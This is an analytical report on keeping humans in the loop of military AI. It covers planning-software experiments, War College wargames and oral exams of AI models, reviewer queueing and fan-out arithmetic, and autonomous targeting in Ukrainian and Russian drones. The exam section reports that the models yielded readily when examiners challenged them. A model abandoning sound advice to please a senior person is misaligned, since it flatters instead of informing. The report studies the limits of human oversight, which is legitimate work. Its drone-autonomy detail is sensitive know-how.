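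This example is probably unfair to the reviewer, who could often repair a plan instead of replacing it, and correcting the choice of sensor is easier than planning a mission from scratch. Still, it shows why a result like DASH 3's is awkward for advocates of teaming. Ohlund presented the gains as a way to help people while leaving the final decisions to them. But if 97% of a tool's plans are valid, a person can raise that score by at most three percentage points and has many more chances to lower it. The person may still be needed for reasons a validity score does not measure, such as legal responsibility or doubts about the objective.

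The Air Force may already have some of the missing data. In DASH 1, it timed the aided crews and scored the software's answers separately. If it also kept the crews' final decisions, it could compare them with the software's answers.

### Staffs that start from the machine's answer

Wargames at the US Army War College give some idea of how people use plans generated by software. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on July 18, 2025, in a course for theater army staff officers. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors discouraged the team from using it at the start, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

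The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realized this thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the players' attachment to the first plan delayed the necessary changes and nearly made them lose the game. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which later thinking stays close to an early answer. It is a different problem from failing to notice an error.

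The other game, on July 1, was a crisis exercise for Army strategists in training, who had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they were able to depart from it. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which was not in the scenario, until the lead facilitator pointed out the omission.

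Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about a situation without precedent. The Taiwan case is weak support for such a broad claim. The students missed the subject too, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. The facilitator who noticed what was missing had run the exercise many times, so he was also drawing on precedent. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential."

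The crisis exercise is more useful as a warning about teams. A second opinion is valuable when the two members make different mistakes, but there they made the same one. A second lesson, from the Pacific game, is that the order of work matters. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before putting it to the software, and that a staff that no longer understands its own plan stop and work without assistance. Both practices take up time that the software is supposed to save.

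Donovan's weaknesses also help explain why these games went so differently from DASH. In a week-long classified wargame in May 2025, War College staff found that Donovan guessed at movement times without calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and needed careful management to remember earlier work. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, add that the contract did not fund fixes, so the system did not improve. The DASH developers, by contrast, wrote tools for one defined decision and changed them daily on the advice of the battle managers beside them. A staff has reason to trust a general-purpose assistant with different tasks than a specialized planner.

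Faculty at the Army's Command and General Staff College saw better results in a wargame they ran in November 2025. AI increased the output of novice planners and deepened their use of doctrine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Beginners may gain more from such help than experienced staffs, just as the junior participants in DASH 3 had more trouble with unfamiliar weapons.

### Four AI models take the War College's oral exam

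The War College has also tested AI without a human partner. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes an oral examination that three faculty panels gave four commercial models in February and March 2026. The college's students, mostly senior officers, take the same examination after their core courses. The examiners spoke with each model aloud, asking two or three questions from the official list of 12 and then follow-up questions. They graded how well it integrated course concepts, thought strategically and communicated. The models received no course materials.

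All four models passed. Anthropic's Claude averaged 3.98, an A, on a scale that runs to 4.33. ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38 and Gemini averaged 3.28, all equivalent to a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models overall as average or better compared with graduating students. One examiner said that no student would ever be as comprehensive and organized as Claude.

The ranking is less certain than the passes. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the 57 grades in the analysis came from only eight examiners, who each gave several. Grades from the same person about the same conversation are not independent, so the test overstates how certain Claude's lead is. The examiners also knew they were grading AI. Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so the older models' grades are best read as a minimum for what AI can now do on such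 an exam.

The most important finding for teaming is that all the models tended to give way when the examiners challenged them. After a question about a planning error, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." That was the correct answer if the plan was wrong. It would be worrying if a model abandoned a sound plan because a senior officer objected, and to test for this, examiners would have to make some mistaken objections on purpose. Software that gives way too easily cannot correct a commander, and players like those in the Pacific game may be too slow to correct the software, so the team's decision could depend on which of them spoke first.

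Boyce and colleagues say that the exam tests a grasp of strategic ideas and does not replicate a senior officer's judgment. No officer took the exam together with a model, so the results cannot show whether either would have helped the other.

### A trial of the team against the machine

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an older Army experiment in which two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, did the same brigade planning. One team worked by hand, and the other used planning software, including a program called CADET. The team with software finished much faster and showed no sign of planning by formula. Using separate teams avoids the practice effect in DASH 1, but with only one team using each method, nobody can tell the software's contribution from the officers' ability.

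A trial today would need at least three conditions, with many crews and the same problems in each. In one, the crew plans without AI. In another, the software's top-ranked plan goes straight into the simulation. In the third, the crew receives the software's plans and may accept, change or reject them before a deadline. Half the crews would start with the software and half without it. Judges would score the final orders without knowing who or what produced them, and a plan that missed the deadline would count as a failure. Civilian studies of how humans and AI perform together already use such comparisons.

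The organizers should also plant some faults, such as an infrared weapon on a cloudy day or a false report of an air defense battery. They could then count how many bad plans people caught and how many good ones they spoiled. Some of the problems should be familiar to the crews, since the DASH 3 scenarios put the crews at a disadvantage.

The Air Force could easily run such a trial. It would need about 430 problems in each condition to distinguish a team that is right 95% of the time from software that is right 90% of the time, at the usual levels of statistical significance and power. DASH 2 covered roughly 20 problems an hour, so each condition would take about 22 hours of simulation, or somewhat more because problems in the same run are related. The software-only runs would need no crews.

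Incentives are one problem, because the companies in these experiments want to sell software and the Air Force has already committed itself to human-machine teaming. Even so, according to a wargaming paper hosted by Scale AI, AI pilot projects yield "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. To test for overmatch as well, the Air Force would have to add an opposing staff with its own AI and let that staff learn from each round how the crews decide which plans to trust.

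## How much time human approval costs

The Air Force has published planning times for its experiments but no approval times. Simple arithmetic can still show when approval would limit a force, given how long one review takes, how many decisions arrive together, how many reviewers are on duty, and whether a signal can reach them.

### A fast planner and a slow reviewer

The time from a question to an approved plan is the machine's time plus the human's time. In DASH 2, a staff took 16 minutes to produce its plans, and the software took about eight seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer then needs four minutes to review the result, whether the staff or the software wrote it.

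| | Planning | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff writes the plans | 960 seconds | 240 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| Software writes the plans | 8 seconds | 240 seconds | 248 seconds |

Planning becomes 120 times faster, but the whole cycle becomes only about 4.8 times faster. Review goes from a fifth of the cycle to 97% of it. Instant planning would raise the overall gain only to a factor of five, while cutting the review to two minutes would raise it to more than nine. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is consistent with this. If the software's own time was negligible, the crews' remaining work took about a seventh of the original time.

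Whether four minutes matters depends on the target. If a missile needs 20 minutes to get there, the strike takes about 24 minutes with the review and 20 without it, so removing the officer saves 17%. That saving makes no difference against a bridge, but if the target is a mobile launcher that drives away after 22 minutes, the missile arrives in time only without the review.

Even then, the force may be able to avoid the delay by launching first and having the officer review the strike during the flight. As long as the missile turns away unless approval arrives, the officer is still in the loop, and a rejection wastes at most one missile. But the missile has to be able to receive an order in flight.

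### When reviewers fall behind

A headquarters faces a stream of decisions, and the useful quantity is the load on its reviewers:

load = arrivals per minute × minutes per review ÷ number of reviewers

At a load of 1 the reviewers can never pause, and above 1 the backlog grows until arrivals slow. Decisions also wait at loads below 1 because they arrive at uneven intervals. With one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is the review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). If each review takes five minutes, a strike waits an average of five minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 45 minutes at a load of 0.9, and 95 minutes at 0.95.

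At five minutes each, 1,000 strikes a day, roughly the American total on the first day of the Iran war, would need 5,000 minutes of review. A day has 1,440 minutes, so that would keep about 3.5 reviewers busy around the clock. If strikes arrive for review at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the formula telephone engineers use for several people answering one queue gives the following waits.

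| Reviewers on duty | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.2 minutes |
| 6 | 0.58 | 20 seconds |

Filling five posts in three eight-hour shifts takes 15 people, which is very few for an operation of that size. The five minutes per target is again only an illustration, and if each target took half an hour, the same day would keep 21 reviewers busy at once. If half the strikes came within four hours, the force would need at least 11 reviewers during that time, even at five minutes each. Planners can reduce this workload by reviewing many fixed targets before the war begins.

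A drone raid is much harder. Suppose 100 drones approach a base within one minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve the engagement of each one. That is 500 seconds of work in 60 seconds, so the base would need at least nine operators, who would be busy 93% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Staying under that level would take 12 operators. If all the drones appeared at once and the crew had 30 seconds, each operator could approve six engagements, so the base would need 17 operators. It would have to keep that many on duty around the clock to be ready for an attack that lasts a minute.

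Five seconds may also be too short for a real judgment. At 15 seconds each, an evenly spaced raid would need 25 operators.

Adding reviewers can clear a backlog but doesn't make each review faster. If the crew has three seconds to decide on each target and a review takes five, approval will come too late no matter how many reviewers there are. A human then has to approve earlier, perhaps with one order to engage everything in the raid.

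### One supervisor and many machines

A person who supervises machines without approving every action can handle more of them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure of how many, called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. A drone that can patrol alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or 10, meaning one person can handle at most ten such drones. An approval rule lowers fan-out by shortening neglect time. If the same drone finds a possible target after every two minutes of patrol and must wait for a one-minute review, its fan-out falls to three.

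The formula can also explain why more autonomy does not always free up people. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot may run longer by itself but need much longer instructions, so the person saves no time. Preset limits could have this problem, because somebody has to write and check them before each mission. Olsen and Goodrich also note that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time without making it more useful.

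The fan-out formula leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell corrected this by adding waiting time to the interaction time. If the patrolling drone usually waits two minutes for its supervisor's attention, the fan-out drops from 10 to 4 (9 ÷ 3 + 1). They tested the idea in a simulation with one person supervising four drones that attacked enemy air defenses. The drones followed planned routes, while the operator changed the routes when threats appeared and gave the commands to arm and fire.

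Counting the time drones spend waiting for an operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%. The largest source of delay was operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where people stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore reduces the queue, but there is still a limit to how many machines that person can watch.

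Later studies reach different conclusions about whether the basic formula is too generous. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions overestimate how many robots a person can manage. The wider the gap between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can, the further the operator falls short of the theoretical maximum. For example, an operator who distrusts a good robot will keep checking it. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, through mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The order in which robots got attention affected this result, so good scheduling may recover some of the capacity lost to human misjudgment.

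Drone warfare in Ukraine starts from a much lower fan-out, since one strike can need several people. A pilot who flies a drone by hand for an entire 12-minute mission has no neglect time and a fan-out of one. If software did the flying and the pilot needed only two minutes to find and mark a target, the fan-out would be six. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian drone maker, gives letting one operator control more drones as one reason for adding autonomous functions, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). This helps Ukraine because it has fewer soldiers than Russia.

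### Missile defense and drone defense

Time for human approval runs out first in defense against fast missiles. A ship's radar might first detect an incoming missile at 25 kilometers, flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound. If the crew wants to hit it at least five kilometers away, they have the 67 seconds it takes the missile to cover the 20 kilometers in between. If tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes eight, the crew has about 49 seconds to decide. If the missile flew at 1,000 meters per second, they would have two seconds.

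A close-in gun leaves the crew even less time. If it opens fire at two kilometers, the slower missile is less than seven seconds from impact. Guns like the Phalanx therefore have an automatic mode, and the crew's main decision is when to turn it on. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised.

People have much more time to decide when the target is slow. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 meters per second would give the same ship more than six minutes. One operator could easily review a single such drone, so the difficulty is how many arrive at once. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS. That is an average of 171 a day, or one every eight minutes, but in raids many arrive together.

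Ukraine is using several degrees of human involvement against incoming drones. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to detect and destroy them without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than supervised automatic fire would. That is plausible for drones over open ground, although the Patriot's friendly-fire losses show that automatic fire can also hit friendly aircraft flying in the same area.

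Other interceptors keep the approval step. 24 Канал reports that, according to Ukraine's Defense Ministry, developers have automated up to 95% of the interception cycle, and the operator only designates the target. The Latvian Blaze interceptor finds and tracks targets itself, but a person decides whether to fire. Automating 95% of the steps would make the cycle 20 times faster only if the remaining 5% took just 5% of the time. In a raid of 100 drones, designating targets one by one would create the same queue as approving them one by one.

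Automatic defenses were still fairly new in 2026. In June, *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, a tiny number compared with the thousands Russia launches. By October, Ukraine had placed more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv, according to *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (NV, 2026). The turrets fire at jet-powered drones on their final approach, when little time remains for human review.

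The Cipher Brief contrasts the Octopus with Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People check the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. The article raises the question of when such a volume makes the checking merely nominal. The average load is smaller than it may seem, since six reviewers on duty around the clock could check 12,000 targets a week at five minutes each. At half an hour each, the work would take 36 reviewers.

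An army at war could supply either number of reviewers if it gave the work priority. But Ukraine is very short of people, with frontline units at 50–60% of their authorized strength, and its reviewers are tired. The article recommends limiting how many priority alerts each person receives in a given period. That would reduce their workload, but the force would then have to decide what to do with the remaining alerts.

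### When no signal gets through

The operator of a jammed drone may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision, so adding reviewers doesn't help. CSIS says almost every uncrewed system has a control link, which it calls a "tether." Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut this link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

One answer to jamming is a better link. Some drones unwind a fiber-optic cable as they fly, which radio jamming cannot affect. These still dominated the battlefield when Ukrainian drone commander Heorhii Volkov spoke to journalist David Kirichenko for CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that crews can fly over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. Russia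 has put mesh networks into its long-range drones so that each can relay signals for others, according to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026). All of these links can keep a person in the loop during an attack, so jamming is not by itself an argument for letting the machine choose.

The other common answer is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. According to 24 Канал, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, told Business Insider that the operator finds a target on the video and marks it. The drone's computer then tracks the target and keeps correcting the flight path until impact, even if the video and the command link both fail. The Hornet attack drone normally communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal but can lose the signal in a steep dive, and its target lock lets it finish the attack when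 that happens.

In this arrangement the operator chooses the target before the link fails, and the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, drones in combat could lock onto a target from an average of one kilometer away, or two in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 30 meters per second covers those distances in about 33 and 67 seconds. A civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time, but the risk is much smaller than with a weapon that searches for an hour.

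Volkov adds that the software often fails in cluttered terrain, where trees cause errors and it can mistake the glint of a puddle for a vehicle. Operators therefore double-check the lock, which they can do only while the link works. This is a good reason to lock on early and keep the link as long as possible.

Long-range drones need more help because they may lose satellite navigation as well as contact with their operator. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites the Defense Ministry's explanation that the drone works out its position by comparing its camera's view of roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. Near the target, the drone switches from manual guidance to autonomous control, and its software looks for military equipment in the video. If no operator has marked a target by then, the software selects one.

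### A drone that chose its own target

A Russian attack on July 6, 2026, shows what can happen when software chooses the final target. A Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. The operators had directed the drone to the station, but its software selected the target there. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

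People therefore chose the place to attack, but the drone chose the object to hit. More reviewers at the launch site could not have corrected that choice without a link to the drone. Ukrainian experts have found other Russian drones with no remote-control antenna and an Nvidia computer on board, which they regard as signs of autonomous operation. Leaving out the antenna makes a drone immune to jamming of the control link, but also means nobody can stop it.

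Accounts differ on how common such weapons are. Zhluktenko says that Ukrainian drones are not yet fully autonomous, because an operator makes the final choice of target. An American veteran in Ukraine's army, call sign "Jackie," told Lawfare in July 2026 that his side now has "self-guiding" and "self-targeting" weapons. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee, a drone used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, can pick out a particular target at a base and work with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

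These accounts are partly compatible, because "self-targeting" may mean choosing among objects in a place that a person selected, as the Molniya did. That falls short of the end-to-end autonomy that CSIS says nobody has fielded. But some drones are now technically able to act without an operator's approval, and the remaining limits increasingly depend on orders. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

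### How often guided drones hit

The best-known hit rates come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and a unit that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of its ranges imply a fivefold one. An attack could also count as successful if the drone landed within a reasonable radius of the target instead of hitting a precise point.

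If these rates are even roughly right, terminal guidance would take a crew that launches ten drones a day from one or two hits to seven or eight, and a person would still pick each target. The new drones are also easier to fly, since CSIS found that training took between 30 minutes and a day. Militaries could therefore get much of the advantage that people attribute to autonomy while keeping a human in the loop.

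The effect on the whole force depends on how many drones have the software. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while its industry built nearly two million drones in total. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) called that "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power." That looks too high, because if the total number of drones stayed the same and half of them became four times as likely to hit, hits would rise 2.5-fold.

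The software has since spread widely. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) reports that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and that larger "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front, followed in 2026. A defense source told Janes, a defense intelligence company, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September 2026, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

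Evidence about how often these newer drones hit is weak. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes a Russian Telegram channel that puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%. The channel has little reason to praise an enemy weapon, but it may exaggerate the threat to get better defenses, and how it arrived at the figure is unknown.

If Ukraine used 10,000 Hornets in three months and 80% succeeded, it would hit about 2,700 targets a month. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts could assess in May. The two figures cover different months, and the second counts only vehicles and only attacks that left enough evidence. Still, the twentyfold gap means outsiders cannot confirm the higher rate.

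### Dogfights and robot wingmen

Close air combat leaves no time for a human to approve each maneuver. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran simulated gun fights between AI programs. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot five to nothing in the simulator, although it had perfect information about the pilot's position. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force had AI fly a modified F-16 against a crewed one in practice dogfights in the air, with safety pilots on board.

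These trials support letting software steer, but they provide little evidence about who should approve a shot. Staying behind an opponent takes steering corrections many times a second. Identifying that opponent as hostile is a separate decision, and a person may have minutes to make it while the aircraft are still far apart. A pilot could approve the attack on a particular aircraft and leave the maneuvering to the software, much as a Ukrainian operator marks a truck and lets the drone finish the dive.

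The fan-out problem also applies to the Air Force's planned robot wingmen, because their supervisor will often be flying a jet too. If each wingman can work alone for 55 seconds and then needs five seconds of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 12 for a person with nothing else to do. A pilot who can spare only a fifth of their attention could manage about two, before allowing for any waiting. If jamming cuts the link between the jets, the pilot cannot approve a wingman's shot even with attention to spare.

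The Air Force has not yet settled on designs for its later wingmen. Up to six could move forward in the program's second round, and work on refining the concepts could finish by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). The Air Force therefore still has time to measure how many aircraft a busy pilot can control and to test what each wingman does when it cannot request approval.

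### Army Cyber Command

Defensive cyber operations can be as short of time as missile defense. US Army Cyber Command, which defends Army networks and attacks those of opponents, still keeps people in the loop. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

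The command gives each AI agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role. Staff watch the agents do routine tasks, and every AI team checks in with a human team daily. A governance board then decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. This is an early form of teaming, since people can give an agent authority one task at a time as they learn how it behaves.

Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That is about 90 times faster, if both figures are calendar time. Each daily check-in would therefore cover the equivalent of about three months of an officer's work. If a person spent a month reviewing the result, the whole process would be less than six times faster. A quick look would preserve most of the speed but might miss errors.

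The governance board offers a way around this by reviewing the agent's performance on a type of task once, however often the agent then repeats the work. This makes most sense for routine tasks whose results people can check later and whose mistakes they can undo. It is less suitable for an attack on another country's network, where each target is different and the damage may spread.

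## Whether a person and an AI decide better together

Human approval takes time even when it goes smoothly, so a force needs to know what benefit it brings. If review is meant to improve accuracy, the gain depends on how often the AI is right, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many of its correct answers the reviewer rejects.

### When review raises accuracy

If these three quantities are p, h and f, the accuracy of the AI and the reviewer together is:

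joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

The first term is the share of answers that were correct and the reviewer left alone. The second is the share that were wrong and the reviewer fixed. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − p)h is greater than pf, meaning the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors. In 1,000 decisions, the AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer fixes 50. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 correct answers, that adds 45 errors, and accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. If the reviewer rejects 10% of the correct answers, that adds 90 errors, and accuracy falls to 86%.

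The formula assumes that every error the reviewer catches becomes a correct answer. That is true when there are only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy. The assumption is too optimistic for plans, because an officer who rejects a bad plan may replace it with another bad one.

As the DASH 3 plan review example showed, a better AI leaves the reviewer less room for mistakes. The table shows the limit on those mistakes for a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors.

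| How often the AI is right | Share of correct answers the reviewer can reject before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 97% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The best DASH 3 tool scored 97%. At that score, this reviewer would do more harm than good if they rejected more than about one in 65 good plans.

A more accurate AI can still make the pair more accurate. If the reviewer keeps catching half of the errors and rejecting 10% of the correct answers, raising the AI's accuracy from 90% to 97% raises the pair's from 86% to 88.8%. But the pair improves less than the AI does alone, so the gap between them grows from 4 points to 8.2.

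Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes in war are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are recommended strikes that the reviewer can only approve or veto. The reviewer with the 10% rejection rate stops 50 wrongful strikes and 90 sound ones. The veto is worth having if a wrongful strike does more than 1.8 times as much harm as canceling a sound one (90 ÷ 50). For a strike on an apartment building, most commanders would put that ratio far higher, so they should want the veto even though it lowers accuracy by four points. In missile defense, canceling a sound interception is often the worse mistake because it may lose the ship. The same reviewer could then do more harm than good, unless some of the radar contacts might be airliners.

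### What happens on average

Advocates of teaming hope for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together decide better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average they found the opposite. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing by it lets researchers compare tests that use different scales.)

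The average combines gains and losses. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 on tasks where the AI was better.

One experiment in the analysis shows the contrast. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same for each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. For every 100 hotel reviews, participants spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they fixed. For every 100 bird pictures, they fixed 17 more than they spoiled, so they must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment over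 the AI's.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse by 0.27 than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance because few experiments tested such tasks. Approving a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a course of action is closer to creating something.

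Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, a somewhat larger shortfall than in the earlier analysis.

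Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and the same omission makes the Air Force's results hard to interpret. The experiments also varied enormously, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies agree on the direction of the effect. An officer who is worse than the software at identifying targets should therefore expect that reviewing its answers will, on average, make them less accurate.

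That expectation comes from tests on doctors, students and online workers, usually with an AI whose accuracy stayed the same throughout. In war, an enemy can change whether the person or the AI judges better, for example by using a decoy that a person can recognize but the software has never seen. Human review may then help far more than it does on average, provided the officer notices that conditions have changed.

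### Identifying aircraft

A reviewer can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, lowers the share of errors the reviewer catches. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good, raises the share of correct answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Lauren Kahn and two colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Most discussion of automation after the incident nevertheless concerned automation bias.

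Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had supposedly finished testing.

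People with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most, changing their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could be worse for an armed force than no introduction.

However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve is therefore much better evidence of who is willing to listen to an AI than of who is misled by one.

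Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

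The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made almost no difference to them.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably inflated, because Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The cadets' total of 516 trials is also close to the number of easier trials in which they received any AI advice, including advice that matched their initial answer. A cadet who was right from the start, received matching advice and kept the same answer may therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

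The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against the public's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Defense One (2026) wrote that West Point's teaching about AI "seemed to work." That may be right, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove an effect of training. A fair test would give the lessons to some cadets and not to others.

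### Deciding whether to strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in simulated drone strikes. In the first of two experiments, 135 undergraduates saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the student's answer at random, and the student could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

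The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had changed their minds regardless of who was right, so they made some use of what they had seen. Students who were less sure of their first answer, or who thought the robot more intelligent, were more likely to change it.

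The participants could not tell that the robot was guessing, because nobody told them which answers were correct. Someone who thinks an adviser is about as good as they are has no strong reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people defer to a machine with no track record than that they ignore signs of its failure. Commanders risk the same deference whenever a new system arrives without published test results, although Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model real target identification.

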